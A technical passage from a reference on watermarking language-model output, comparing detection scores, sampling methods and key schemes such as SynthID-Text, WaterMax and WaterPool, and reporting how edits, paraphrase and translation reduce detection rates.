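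Sander and colleagues' objection about training data is harder to answer. The detector learns how much choice one model had on one kind of text, and that amount changes with the model, language or temperature. With a simulated threshold, the mismatch would make the detector miss more watermarked texts but would not cause extra false alarms. Sander and colleagues report that their trained detector degraded sharply on unfamiliar kinds of text. They built it from the published description and could not match the original results, so the size of this effect in Google's own detector is uncertain. They also state that the Bayesian detector is not open source, but Google DeepMind's public repository contains code for the mean, weighted mean and Bayesian scores.

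### Weighting tokens by entropy

Sander and colleagues weight tokens instead of layers. Their detector runs a language model over the finished text to estimate the entropy at each position. It gives the most predictable token a weight of 0.1, the least predictable a weight of 1 and the others a weight in between. Positions where the next token was almost certain therefore add much less noise.

In the mixture of 100 weather-like steps and 300 steps where the next token is certain, the weights are 1 and 0.1. The weighted total of −log u then averages 66.5 for marked text and 130 for unrelated text, and weighting lowers the p-value from 0.0004 to roughly 10⁻¹⁴. This assumes the detector knows the entropy exactly. A real detector lacks the prompt and often the original model, so its entropy estimates are rougher.

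Sander and colleagues measured the gain on answers of up to 400 tokens from the open model Qwen3.5-27B.

| Source of the entropy estimates | Median p-value | Time per token | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007 ms | 0 GB |
| Compressed 0.8B model | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.115 ms | 1.4 GB |
| The 27B model itself | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.213 ms | 50.1 GB |

The small model provides a useful part of the gain with modest extra computation, but the detector then needs a language model.

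A weighted sum of exponential costs no longer follows an exact Gamma distribution. Sander and colleagues fit a Gamma curve with the same mean and variance, and on a million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages the false positive rate did not exceed its stated level. A million passages are too few to test p-values far below one in a million, where the fit is less reliable. With their score, log(1 − u), the fitted curve falls faster than the true distribution, so the p-value for the 400-token mixture is several times too small. This would not change the verdict on that text, but it could matter for a detector that relies on extreme thresholds.

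*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found only modest gains from using entropy. Its detector discarded every token below an entropy threshold instead of reducing its weight. Entropy was also harder to estimate because the watermarked text was a model's rewrite of existing passages, which the detector did not have. A word that the original passage almost forced could therefore look like a free choice.

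### Comparing the whole distribution instead of the sum

A sum reduces the keyed numbers to a single figure. Goodness-of-fit tests, which long predate language models, instead compare the whole set with the distribution that unrelated text would produce.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the greatest difference between the observed and expected shares of numbers below any given point. For exponential-minimum sampling, the keyed numbers of unrelated tokens are uniform, so about 60% of them are below 0.6. In watermarked text made of weather-like steps, only 24% are, and this difference of about 0.36 is the greatest at any point. In an unrelated text of 100 tokens, the greatest difference exceeds 0.16 only about 1% of the time. The chi-squared test sorts the numbers into equal bins and compares the count in each bin with the expected count. The Anderson–Darling test compares the same shares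 as Kolmogorov–Smirnov but adds up the differences across the whole range, with extra weight at both ends.

*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* compares eight such tests with the best of several sums. Three open models continued 1,000 web documents at various temperatures. The table shows the percentage of watermarked texts each detector missed, averaged over the models, at a 1% false positive rate.

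| Method | Temperature | Tokens | Best sum | Anderson–Darling | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential-minimum | 0.3 | 200 | 18.5 | 15.5 | 18.5 |
| Exponential-minimum | 0.3 | 400 | 15.1 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Exponential-minimum | 0.7 | 200 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Exponential-minimum | 0.7 | 400 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tournament | 0.3 | 200 | 58.8 | 53.5 | 36.4 |
| Tournament | 0.3 | 400 | 44.4 | 24.5 | 10.4 |
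| Tournament | 0.7 | 200 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Tournament | 0.7 | 400 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The gains are largest at temperature 0.3, and repetition explains much of the improvement there. Models repeat themselves more at low temperatures, and the detectors in these experiments scored every repetition. Repeated numbers give the distribution a staircase shape that a goodness-of-fit test detects. Without the repeats, the tests did only about as well as the sums.

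Repetition is poor evidence of a watermark, because people repeat themselves too. The chi-squared test responds to any departure from the expected distribution, including an excess of low keyed numbers, which the watermark never causes. In one text that OPT-1.3B wrote at temperature 0.1, the numbers departed from uniform in the opposite direction from those in a text written at temperature 1.0. A test that flagged the first text would be responding to its repetition. The measured false positive rates, between 0.4% and 1.5%, came from 1,000 ordinary web texts written by people. Lists, forms or song lyrics could easily produce higher rates. A detector that skips repeats avoids this problem but loses most of the advantage at low temperatures.

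The improvement at temperature 0.7 is smaller in absolute terms because the sums already missed few texts. For tournament sampling, the comparison used continuous scores and weighted every layer equally, so it does not show that a goodness-of-fit test would beat the Bayesian score on SynthID-Text's bits.

### Documents that are only partly watermarked

People often paste a model's paragraphs into their own writing. The unwatermarked tokens dilute the signal, just as predictable ones do. If 100 weather-like tokens sit inside a document of 10,000, the total averages 9,936.5, while totals for unrelated documents vary by about 100 on either side of 10,000. The p-value is about 0.26, too high to count as evidence of a watermark.

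A detector can instead search for the passage. Sander and colleagues slide windows of 50, 100, 200 tokens and so on across the document, each overlapping the next by half, and look for the lowest p-value. Testing many windows makes a low p-value more likely by chance, so the detector multiplies the lowest one by the number of windows. A 10,000-token document has about 800 windows. If one of them matched the 100-token passage exactly, its p-value would rise from 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is still overwhelming evidence. The detector also tests the whole document and combinations of several windows, then multiplies the lowest of the three resulting p-values by 3.

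Sander and colleagues placed 400 watermarked tokens inside Wikipedia text. Testing the whole document gave p-values above 0.01 once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens, while the search still gave p-values below 0.0001 at 12,000. Scattered passages were harder to detect. In an 8,000-token document, the search still worked when the 400 tokens were split into three pieces, but not when they were split into five pieces of about 80 tokens each.

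He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text*, calculate the minimum number of tokens that still carry the watermark, which detection alone does not show. They can do this for a whole document or any part of it, with 95% confidence. The guarantee covers all possible selections at once, so a reader can look at the evidence before choosing which passages to examine.

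The method first converts each keyed number into a score that is positive if the number is above 0.5 and negative if it is below. In unrelated text, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the size of the score. The method uses only the sizes to estimate where watermarked passages are, and gives tokens there more weight. It then tests for an excess of positive signs among the highest-ranked tokens. Because the weights do not depend on the signs, a poor estimate of where the passages are makes the test weaker but not invalid.

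The program uses the test to work out how many tokens in a chosen passage must be watermarked. A set of tokens could plausibly be entirely unwatermarked if the test does not reject it. Among all such sets, the program finds the one that leaves out the fewest of the passage's tokens. At least that many must be watermarked, unless the test has made one of its rare errors. A mathematical shortcut avoids having to list all the sets.

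He and colleagues tried this on a 5,454-token report about a database failure. The report combined excerpts from a published account with three analyses that Qwen3.5-9B had written using exponential-minimum sampling and then lightly revised without the watermark. They scored each distinct four-token context only once, which excluded 231 positions. Of the remaining tokens, 2,008 still carried the signal, or 36.8% of the document. The method certified that at least 869 tokens did, or 15.9% of the document. Without the location weights, it certified at least 807.

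The minimum is looser for short passages. The best 128-token window had a certified share of only 1.6%, although nearly all of the tokens in the model's analyses carried the signal. Longer selections give a tighter minimum because their evidence accumulates. For three excerpts totaling 1,868 tokens, the separate minimums added up to 273 tokens, but testing the excerpts together certified 674, or 36.1%. The true share was 97.5%. A low certified share is therefore not evidence that a person wrote most of a passage.

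The costs alone cannot give a matching maximum for the number of watermarked tokens. Where the model had only one possible token, a watermarked token's cost has the same distribution as an unrelated token's, so a text could contain any number of such tokens without lowering the expected total.

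## Which method gives the strongest evidence for a text of given length?

For unedited text, exponential-minimum sampling and a tournament with many layers give roughly equal evidence per token. Published tests differ on which gives more, probably largely because their detectors score the tournament differently. WaterMax can match both, but only by generating many drafts.

### A common yardstick

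The costs from earlier sections allow a rough comparison of the methods before any experiment. For one token, the strength of the evidence can be measured as the amount by which a watermark lowers the average cost, divided by the standard deviation of the cost in unrelated text. Over T tokens, the total reduction grows T-fold but the standard deviation only √T-fold, so the ratio for the whole text is √T times the ratio for one token.

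For exponential-minimum sampling, the standard deviation of −log u is 1, so the reading per token is 1 − C. For one tournament layer, the gap is (1 − C)/4 and the standard deviation is 1/2, so the reading is (1 − C)/2. WaterMax's score is already in standard deviations. The table applies this measure to 100 tokens of the weather example. For WaterMax, the text is split into ten chunks, with eight independent drafts of each.

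| Method and statistic | Reading | p-value at the watermarked average |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential-minimum, −log u | 6.4 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Exponential-minimum, log(1 − u) | 8.9 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Tournament, one layer | 3.2 | 0.0009 |
| Tournament, three layers | 5.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| WaterMax | 4.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Because the number of tokens needed for detection varies with the inverse square of the reading, a one-layer tournament needs four times as many tokens as exponential-minimum sampling with −log u, and WaterMax at these settings needs about twice as many. Sander and colleagues use the same measure to calculate how much switching between two keys weakens their own watermark. If it uses each key half the time, the reading falls by a factor of √2, so detection takes twice as many tokens. By default, it uses the second key for a tenth of the tokens, and the reading is about 91% of its single-key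 value.

In the weather example, the signal falls by about 7% per layer over the first three tournament layers. If it continues to fall by 7% to 9% per layer, thirty layers give a reading between about 6 and 7.5 when all layers count equally, and about 8 with the best weights. If every layer were as strong as the first, m layers would multiply the reading by √m, so four layers would equal exponential-minimum sampling with −log u and thirty would reach 17.4. The gain from weighting may be smaller on real text. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* reports that SynthID-Text's weighted sum performs much like the unweighted one, especially at high temperatures.

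The methods' ranking also changes with the model's certainty. When one token has probability 0.95 and another 0.05 at every step, exponential-minimum sampling gives a reading of 0.95 per 100 tokens with −log u and 1.6 with log(1 − u). WaterMax could reach about 3 if its drafts shared few keyed numbers, because ten-token drafts often differ even when each token is nearly certain. This fits WaterMax's large lead in Giboulot and Furon's test on Llama-2.

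### What the yardstick leaves out

The table's first two rows show the main weakness of measuring evidence in standard deviations. Both rows describe the same watermarked text, and log(1 − u) has the higher reading, but the p-value for −log u is 100,000 times smaller. In unrelated text, very low totals are much more common with log(1 − u), and standard deviations don't reflect this difference.

The tournament's count of 1s lies between these cases, because it follows the normal curve closely. A reading of 8 on that curve gives a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the tournament would need a reading of about 8.6 to match exponential-minimum sampling's p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. So for text like the weather example, a thirty-layer tournament can give weaker evidence than exponential-minimum sampling even when its reading is higher.

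The shape of the tails matters much less at a false positive rate of 1%, where the threshold is only a little over two standard deviations from the average. A text with a reading of 4 and one with a reading of 8 are both detected. The detection rate depends on the texts with the weakest signal and on how widely watermarked totals scatter, which the yardstick also does not measure. A method could therefore have a lower median p-value than another and still miss more texts at 1%.

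A detector with access to the model could get more evidence from the same text. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) derives the best score for the chosen tokens' keyed numbers under exponential-minimum sampling. This score multiplies each log u by 1/p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave the token. An unlikely token chosen only because its keyed number was very high therefore counts for much more than a token that would probably have been chosen anyway. For 100 weather-like steps, this score would typically give a p-value below 10⁻²². The ordinary score, −log u, reaches 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ without using any probabilities, so it loses only a modest part of the available evidence on such text.

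The ideal score has no simple formula for its p-value, and computing the score requires the original probabilities, which depend on the whole preceding context. In the experiments, it gave extremely low p-values on intact text but lost that advantage under any attack.

### Google's test puts the tournament ahead

Dathathri and colleagues compared SynthID-Text with exponential-minimum sampling, which they call Gumbel sampling, on three small instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The models answered questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for plain explanations, at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. Both methods used the same four-token seed generator and the same rule for recurring contexts. The team used 10,000 prompts and set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate using human answers.

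SynthID-Text detected more texts than the other method at the same length. Its advantage was largest when entropy was low, as at low temperatures, and shrank as entropy rose.

One likely reason is that later tournament layers keep more of their strength when the model is nearly certain. The choice of score for exponential-minimum sampling also matters most in that case, with readings of 0.95 and 1.6 for the nearly certain step.

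The comparison was meant to isolate the sampling algorithm, but two samplers with different keyed numbers cannot share a scoring function. SynthID-Text was scored with its trained Bayesian detector, so the result applies to the sampler and detector together. Operators who prefer a detector with a formula for its p-value cannot assume they would get the same result.

### A rephrasing test puts exponential-minimum sampling ahead

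*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* reaches the opposite result on a different task, in which a model watermarks an existing text by rewriting it, for example to help a publisher trace copies. In the main comparison, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rewrote 100 Dickens passages of about 200 tokens each, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2 and with several top-p settings. For each combination, the researchers plotted the median p-value against measures of quality, such as another language model's score for how natural the rewrite was.

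Exponential-minimum sampling gave the best combinations of detection and quality. MorphMark, a variant of the green list that adapts its strength to the context, and SynthID-Text came next. The researchers tested SynthID-Text with 10, 20 and 30 layers and scored it with the plain and weighted means, but not with the Bayesian score.

This ranking applies to ordinary random sampling. Beam search improved the other methods considerably, but it can't help exponential-minimum sampling, because the key and context fully determine the next token in that method.

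WaterMax did poorly, which surprised the researchers. They chose among four or eight drafts of 4 to 16 tokens, and for 200 tokens the formula for independent drafts predicts readings between about 3.6 and 10. The most likely explanation is that the drafts were not independent. A rewrite has to follow its source closely, so short drafts of the same few words are often identical. The test also scored drafts by counting green tokens, and these counts often tie when drafts have only four tokens.

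Temperature affected the evidence at least as much as the choice of method. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote English Wikipedia text with exponential-minimum sampling, the median p-value for outputs of 400 to 600 tokens was 0.015 at temperature 0.8, 0.00015 at 1.0 and 7 × 10⁻⁹ at 1.2. Larger models left weaker watermarks because their next-token distributions had lower entropy. On programming tasks, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught practically none of the correct programs that Llama-3.3-70B rewrote at any temperature tested up to 1.4. With the 8B model it caught 29% of the correct programs at temperature 1.4, but only 71% of the model's programs still passed their tests at that temperature.

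### Why the results differ

The two tests differ in the model, the task, the measure and the detector, so we can't tell from them which difference is responsible. A third test, in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026), resembles Google's much more closely. Like Google's, it used 30 layers and a four-token window and measured the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,000 ELI5 questions in 200 tokens at temperature 0.7. Exponential-minimum sampling did better than SynthID-Text.

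The most obvious remaining difference is the score. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the tournament's 1s with equal weights and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for exponential-minimum sampling. The model is also different, and top-k kept 50 tokens instead of 100, so the score may not be the whole explanation.

| Test | Text | Tournament score | Measure | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dathathri and colleagues | Answers to questions | Bayesian | TPR at 1% FPR | Tournament |
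| *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* | Rewritten Dickens | Plain and weighted means | Median p-value, with quality | Exponential-minimum |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Answers to questions | Plain count | TPR at 1% FPR | Exponential-minimum |
| *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* | Continued web pages | Plain sum | Missed texts at 1% FPR | Exponential-minimum |
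| Sander and colleagues | Mathematical reasoning | Weighted mean | Average log p-value | Nearly equal |

The tournament leads only in the row with the Bayesian score. In the test on continued web pages, with 200 tokens at temperature 0.3, the best sum missed about three times as many texts from the tournament as from exponential-minimum sampling. Google, by contrast, found the tournament's advantage to be greatest at low temperatures. However, the web-page test used continuous scores instead of bits and counted every repeated phrase.

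In Sander and colleagues' experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to mathematical problems. The p-value, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was 10⁻¹⁴·⁹ for exponential-minimum sampling and 10⁻¹⁴·⁴ for a ten-layer tournament. Such a small difference is weak evidence that either sampler is better, because the team kept only solutions that passed its quality checks, so the averages cover different sets of solutions. The team's own two-key watermark reached 10⁻³³, even though the second key weakens the signal. Its detector weighted tokens by entropy, and that change to the score made far more difference than the choice between the two samplers.

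Repetition may also have contributed to the rephrasing result. Exponential-minimum sampling tends to repeat itself when its seeds recur, and the test used a window of only two tokens, so seeds recurred more often than with Google's four. The quality measures included how predictable the text was to a language model, which could have given repetitive text better scores. Piet and colleagues had rejected a similar measure, perplexity, for that reason.

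The evidence therefore favours exponential-minimum sampling when the detector uses a simple sum, and tournament sampling when the operator can train a detector on suitable text. A decisive test would apply the best available score for each sampler to the same texts, but none of the five does this.

### One optimisation problem with different limits

Gloaguen and colleagues also offer a theoretical comparison. They start from a detector that adds up keyed scores, with high values for watermarked text. At each step the seed gives every token x a score g(x), and the watermark replaces the model's distribution p with another distribution q. The aim is to make the expected score

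Σ q(x)g(x)

as large as possible. Without any restriction, the best policy is to write the highest-scoring token every time. In the weather example each of the four words would then appear equally often, whatever the model preferred. A useful watermark therefore needs a limit on how far q may depart from p, and different limits lead to different known methods.

For one tournament layer the scores are bits, and the limit applies to the chi-squared distance, Σ (q(x) − p(x))²/p(x). This distance penalises a given change in probability more heavily when the token was unlikely to begin with. With a suitable strength of penalty, the problem is to maximise

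Σ q(x)g(x) − ½ Σ (q(x) − p(x))²/p(x).

Setting the derivative for each token to zero gives q(x) = p(x) × (1 + g(x) − μ), with the same constant μ for every token. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, μ equals r, the total probability of the tokens with a 1. This is the layer rule of SynthID-Text. In the worked example's first layer, where grey and cloudy have a 1, the rule raises the expected bit from 0.55 to 0.7975 at a chi-squared distance of 0.2475. No other distribution within that distance has a higher expected bit. Each further layer solves the same problem, starting from the previous layer's output.

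Exponential-minimum sampling comes from a different kind of limit. A single seed may change the distribution by any amount, but the average over seeds must equal p exactly. The scores are the Gumbel noise from the earlier section, and the solution is to write the token with the largest g(x) + log p(x).

Every distortion-free rule chooses each token with its original probability, so the average of log p(x) over the chosen tokens is the same for all such rules. The one with the highest average of g(x) + log p(x) therefore also has the highest average of g(x). Choosing the token with the largest sum at every step maximizes the average sum, and the Gumbel-max trick guarantees that this rule is distortion-free.

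The green-list rule also fits the scheme. It is the exact solution when the limit applies to each seed separately, as it does for the tournament, but distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of q(x)/p(x).

### What "optimal" means here

These results concern the expected score for a given type of keyed score, so they do not establish which method gives the lowest p-value or detects the most texts. The table at the start of this section shows that two scores for the same text can rank differently by average and by p-value. The optimality of exponential-minimum sampling among distortion-free rules also does not imply that it beats a tournament, because the tournament uses bits instead of Gumbel noise. Gloaguen and colleagues cite this optimality when explaining their detection results, but they acknowledge in an appendix that it guarantees nothing across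 different types of score.

The theory also treats one step at a time and takes the detector as given. Each tournament layer is therefore optimal on its own, but the series may not be. For example, Chen and colleagues improved detection by weakening layers, which in the framework means penalizing distance more strongly.

The framework is most useful for finding new methods by changing the limit. For example, if exponential-minimum sampling is allowed to distort the average distribution a little, the best rule replaces log p(x) with log p(x)/(1 + δ), which is the same as running the ordinary method at a higher temperature. Setting δ to 1 doubles the temperature. This changes the model's probabilities a lot, but in the weather example it raises the reading for 100 tokens with −log u only modestly, from 6.4 to 7.1.

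Another new method keeps the average log-probability of the chosen tokens unchanged but lets their individual probabilities shift. Probabilities of 0.60 for grey, 0.13 for overcast, 0.22 for gloomy and 0.05 for cloudy would meet this constraint, though they clearly differ from the original ones. Every distortion-free rule also meets it, so for the same type of score, the best rule under this constraint is on average at least as strong as the best distortion-free rule.

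In the tests on Llama-3.1-8B, this method detected more texts than exponential-minimum sampling when perplexity matched that of unwatermarked text. It also detected more when the researchers judged quality by accuracy on two programming benchmarks and one mathematics benchmark. The method performed worse with scores whose distributions had heavier tails, while the type of score made almost no difference for methods that limit each seed separately.

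Piet and colleagues had already found evidence that the amount of distortion allowed can matter more than the choice of sampler. On Llama 2 7B-chat, they compared exponential-minimum sampling with the green list, but not SynthID-Text, by the median number of tokens needed for a p-value below 0.02. When a loss of at most 1% on their quality rating was allowed, the green list needed about 50 to 60 tokens at temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and beat every other method they tested in that range. Exponential-minimum sampling was slightly ahead only at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the model always writes its most likely token, so a distortion-free method has no other tokens to choose from. The green list adds its bonus before the temperature takes effect, so it can still change which token is most likely.

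## What happens when the text has been edited or the key must be searched for?

When an editor replaces a word in a watermarked text, the new word has no connection with the key, so its expected alignment cost returns to the average for unrelated text. With exponential-minimum sampling in the weather example, that average is 1 instead of 0.365. If the key module hashes the preceding tokens, the edit also affects detection of later words. Suppose it hashes the last four tokens and an editor changes "cold" to "chilly" in "The weather today is cold and grey". Although "grey" is unchanged, the detector now hashes "today is chilly and", gets a different seed and looks up the wrong keyed number for "grey". This happens at each of the four positions after the changed word.

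If an editor replaces a random share e of the tokens and the hash covers the h preceding tokens, a token still provides evidence of the watermark with probability (1 − e)^(h+1), because it and those h tokens must all be unchanged.

| Tokens replaced | Seed always recovered | Four-token hash | Eight-token hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 39% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 13% |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 4% |

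With 100 weather-like tokens and no edits, exponential-minimum sampling gives a typical p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Replacing 10% of the tokens would raise it to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ if the detector still had every seed, and to 8 × 10⁻⁶ if the seeds came from a four-token hash.

A context hash does recover by itself. A few tokens after an inserted or deleted word, the window contains only original text again.

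### The price of trying several keys

When it is unclear which key was used, a detector can try several candidates and keep the one that best fits the text. This makes it more likely to use the right key, but also gives unrelated text several chances to fit by luck.

For exponential-minimum sampling, the alarm clocks of the earlier section show how much this costs. Under k candidate keys, an unrelated token has k independent clocks, and the first of them rings after an average wait of 1/k. For a watermarked token with probability p, the right key's clock has rate 1/p and the k − 1 wrong keys add a rate of k − 1. The lowest cost then has mean p/(1 + (k − 1)p). Each token appears with its own probability, so the overall mean is

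Σ pᵢ² / (1 + (k − 1)pᵢ).

With four keys, the weather example gives 0.165 for watermarked text and 0.25 for unrelated text. The standard deviation for unrelated text is also 0.25, so the gain per token falls from 0.635 to about 0.34 standard deviations.

| Keys tried per token | Mean, unrelated | Mean, watermarked | Gap in standard deviations | Tokens needed, relative to one key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
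| 1 | 1 | 0.365 | 0.635 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.258 | 0.484 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.340 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.189 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0097 | 0.028 | about 520 |

Kodama and colleagues show that the Gamma formula for the p-value still holds if ks replaces the total cost s. With four keys, 100 weather-like tokens then have a typical p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

Searching for the key raises the p-value much less if one key serves the whole text. The detector can then add up all the costs under each key and keep the lowest total. A wrong key would have to produce a low total over the entire text by chance, and searching k keys raises the p-value at most k-fold. Four keys would raise 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and a million keys would raise it to 4 × 10⁻¹².

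Green-list watermarks are hard to detect when the detector must try several keys at every token. If half the vocabulary is green under each of four keys, an unrelated token is green under at least one of them 94% of the time, so watermarking can raise that rate by at most 6 percentage points. Kodama and colleagues suggest using a single key per position with green-list methods.

### Aligning the text with a fixed key sequence

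Kuditipudi and colleagues replace the context hash with a secret sequence of n entries. The generator starts at a random entry and uses one entry per token, so replacing a word affects only that word's score. The detector has to find the starting point, so it compares the text, or each block of it, with every stretch of the sequence and keeps the lowest total score.

This search is over whole texts, so it adds little to the length of text needed for detection. The bounds on the p-value grow in proportion to n but shrink exponentially with the length of the text. In the experiments, when the key sequence was lengthened from 64 to 4,096 entries, the exponential method needed only 4 to 8 more tokens to reach about the same power, and inverse transform sampling needed 10 to 20 more.

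Insertions and deletions need something more, because they shift every later token against the sequence. The remedy comes from edit distance, a standard measure of how many insertions and deletions separate two strings. At each step the detector can match the next token with the next key entry, skip the entry (in case someone deleted a word) or skip the token (in case someone inserted one). A match adds the token's ordinary cost, and a skip adds a fixed penalty γ. Writing y₁ and ξ₁ for the next token and entry, and y′ and ξ′ for what remains after them, the lowest total is

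d(y, ξ) = min { d(y′, ξ′) + cost(y₁, ξ₁), d(y, ξ′) + γ, d(y′, ξ) + γ }.

Suppose the four tokens of "overcast but mostly dry" have alignment costs of 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and an editor inserts "still" after "but". Without skips, the detector compares the last three tokens of the new text with the wrong key entries. These mismatches add an average of 1 each, for a total of 3.3. With a skip penalty γ of 0.4, the detector can skip "still", match the other four tokens and skip the one leftover key entry, for a total of 1.6.

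Skips also help unrelated text match the key, because they allow many more alignments. A low skip penalty γ therefore tolerates more editing but weakens detection when the key sequence is long. Kuditipudi and colleagues tuned γ to 0.4 for inverse transform sampling and to 0 for the exponential method. In the exponential method, each aligned token adds log(1 − u) to the alignment cost, which is always negative, so skipping a token loses whatever evidence it had even when γ is 0.

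The lowest total over thousands of overlapping alignments has no textbook distribution. The detector therefore runs a permutation test. It computes the lowest total with the real key sequence, then repeats the whole computation with T freshly drawn sequences. The p-value is

(1 + number of fresh sequences with a total at least as low) / (T + 1).

If the text is unrelated to the key, the real sequence is one more random sequence, equally likely to take any rank among the T + 1. The test is valid for any text and any alignment cost, but it is slow. With 5,000 fresh sequences, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0002, and a false positive rate of one in a million would require about a million fresh sequences for each text. To save time, Kuditipudi and colleagues scored 5,000 human-written passages once in most of their experiments and ranked each watermarked text's score among theirs.

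The exponential method with edit distance reached a median p-value of 0.01 from 35 tokens of news continuations by OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, even after random edits to 40% to 50% of the tokens. At that median, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch half the texts. Edit distance made little difference for substitutions but a large difference for insertions and deletions.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also machine-translated the texts into another language and back. After translation through French, the plain exponential method did about as well as the version with edit distance, because snippets of the original wording survived. In one example, "soft on dependency" came back as "gentle on addiction", yet the detector returned its lowest possible p-value from the first 50 tokens. After translation through Russian, only the edit-distance version reliably gave median p-values below 0.05.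 They did not check systematically that the translations kept the meaning, so some of the weaker detection may come from translations too poor to publish.

Answers to instructions carried less evidence of the watermark even before editing. Alpaca-7B answered 200 instructions in at most 200 tokens each, and about a quarter of its unedited answers had a p-value of 0.01 or less. The p-values came close to zero only when the watermark potential, summed over all tokens, exceeded about 60. Alpaca averaged 0.28 per token, so a typical answer would need about 214 tokens to reach that total, which is over the 200-token limit. Translation weakened detection further.

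The fixed sequence also limits how many texts an operator can generate. Two texts that start near the same place in the sequence share random numbers. To make this unlikely, the sequence's length n has to be much larger than the length of a text times the square of the number of texts. For 1,000 texts of 200 tokens, that means far more than 200 million entries, and the detector's search time grows in proportion to n.

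### Looking up the key by meaning

Huang and Wan instead give every generated text its own random key. Their key module, WaterPool, uses a language encoder to turn each finished text into 128 numbers that represent its meaning, and stores these numbers with the key. To check a text, the detector encodes it the same way, finds the stored entry with the most similar meaning, and computes the alignment costs using only that entry's key.

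The detector can search millions of entries without correcting for multiple testing, because it chooses the key by the text's meaning and not by the costs the key produces. If a text is unrelated to the watermark, the retrieved key is a random key, and its costs have their usual distribution. If the text is watermarked, the expected gap is at least the mark module's usual gap multiplied by the probability of retrieving the right key. In the weather example, where the usual gap is 0.635, a retriever that succeeded 90% of the time would give an expected gap of at least 0.57.

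Huang and Wan tested WaterPool with three mark modules on about 3,000 prompts, generating 20 texts for each. They then added, deleted or replaced 10% of the tokens at random, paraphrased the texts with a model called Dipper, or translated them into another language and back. The table gives the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate for open-ended text from OPT-1.3B.

| Mark module | Key module | Unedited | 10% random edits | Paraphrase | Translation |
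|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential-minimum | Fixed sequence | 97.2% | 93.5% | 18.3% | 31.1% |
| Exponential-minimum | WaterPool | 98.4% | 96.7% | 26.2% | 51.4% |
| Inverse transform | Fixed sequence | 73.4% | 26.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Inverse transform | WaterPool | 92.6% | 68.5% | 4.1% | 10.8% |
| Green list | Context hash | 98.4% | 88.9% | 15.1% | 29.5% |
| Green list | WaterPool | 98.3% | 95.3% | 24.6% | 42.3% |

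The unedited column for inverse transform sampling shows how much searching alone lowers the rate, which rises from 73.4% to 92.6% when the detector no longer has to search the sequence for the best fit. In the green-list rows, WaterPool prevents much of the loss that random edits cause with a context hash.

After paraphrasing, however, the detector caught only about a quarter of the texts from exponential-minimum sampling, even with WaterPool. Huang and Wan report that retrieval finds the right key almost every time, so most of this loss must come from changes to the words. If the paraphrase has replaced the model's word, the detector cannot recover that word's score, even with the right key. On long answers to questions, the detection rate for exponential-minimum sampling with WaterPool was higher, at 36.2% after paraphrasing and 72.6% after translation.

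A large database does little harm to retrieval. Huang and Wan added more than 100 million fragments of web text as decoys, replaced the key with a random one whenever the retriever picked a decoy, and found that detection remained stable. Each entry takes 260 bytes. They estimate that ChatGPT generates two billion texts a month, which would add about 520 gigabytes to the database each month.

WaterPool resembles the plain store of outputs described at the start of this reference, but it uses similarity only to find a key. A detector that flags any text similar to a stored one may wrongly flag other people's answers to the same question. When Huang and Wan used 1.8 million answers that other models gave to the same prompts as their unwatermarked texts, WaterPool's detection rates barely changed, while the plain store did far worse than the watermarks. The privacy objection still applies, though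 less strongly, because the operator keeps a summary of the meaning of everything the model writes.

### Deriving the key from the meaning of the context

SimKey, the key module of Kodama and colleagues, does not need a store. Like a context hash, it computes the key from the preceding text, but it hashes the meaning of that text instead of its exact words.

A small encoder turns the context, eight tokens in the experiments, into a vector of 384 numbers. SimKey compares this vector with b secret random directions and records for each whether the vector points towards it or away from it. The resulting b bits, together with a secret value, go into an ordinary hash function, which returns the key. If an edit turns the vector by an angle θ, all the bits stay the same with probability

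(1 − θ/180°)^b.

With four bits, a turn of 20° leaves the key unchanged 62% of the time, and two unrelated contexts at 90° share a key about 6% of the time. With eight bits, these figures fall to 39% and 0.4%. More bits separate unrelated contexts better but make the key more sensitive to harmless edits.

To avoid repeating the same key when a text stays on one subject, SimKey draws a number from 1 to 4 at random for each token, and each number has its own set of random directions. The detector doesn't know which number the generator drew, so it tries all four at every position and keeps the lowest cost. In the weather example, this kind of search would require about 3.5 times as many tokens as a single known key.

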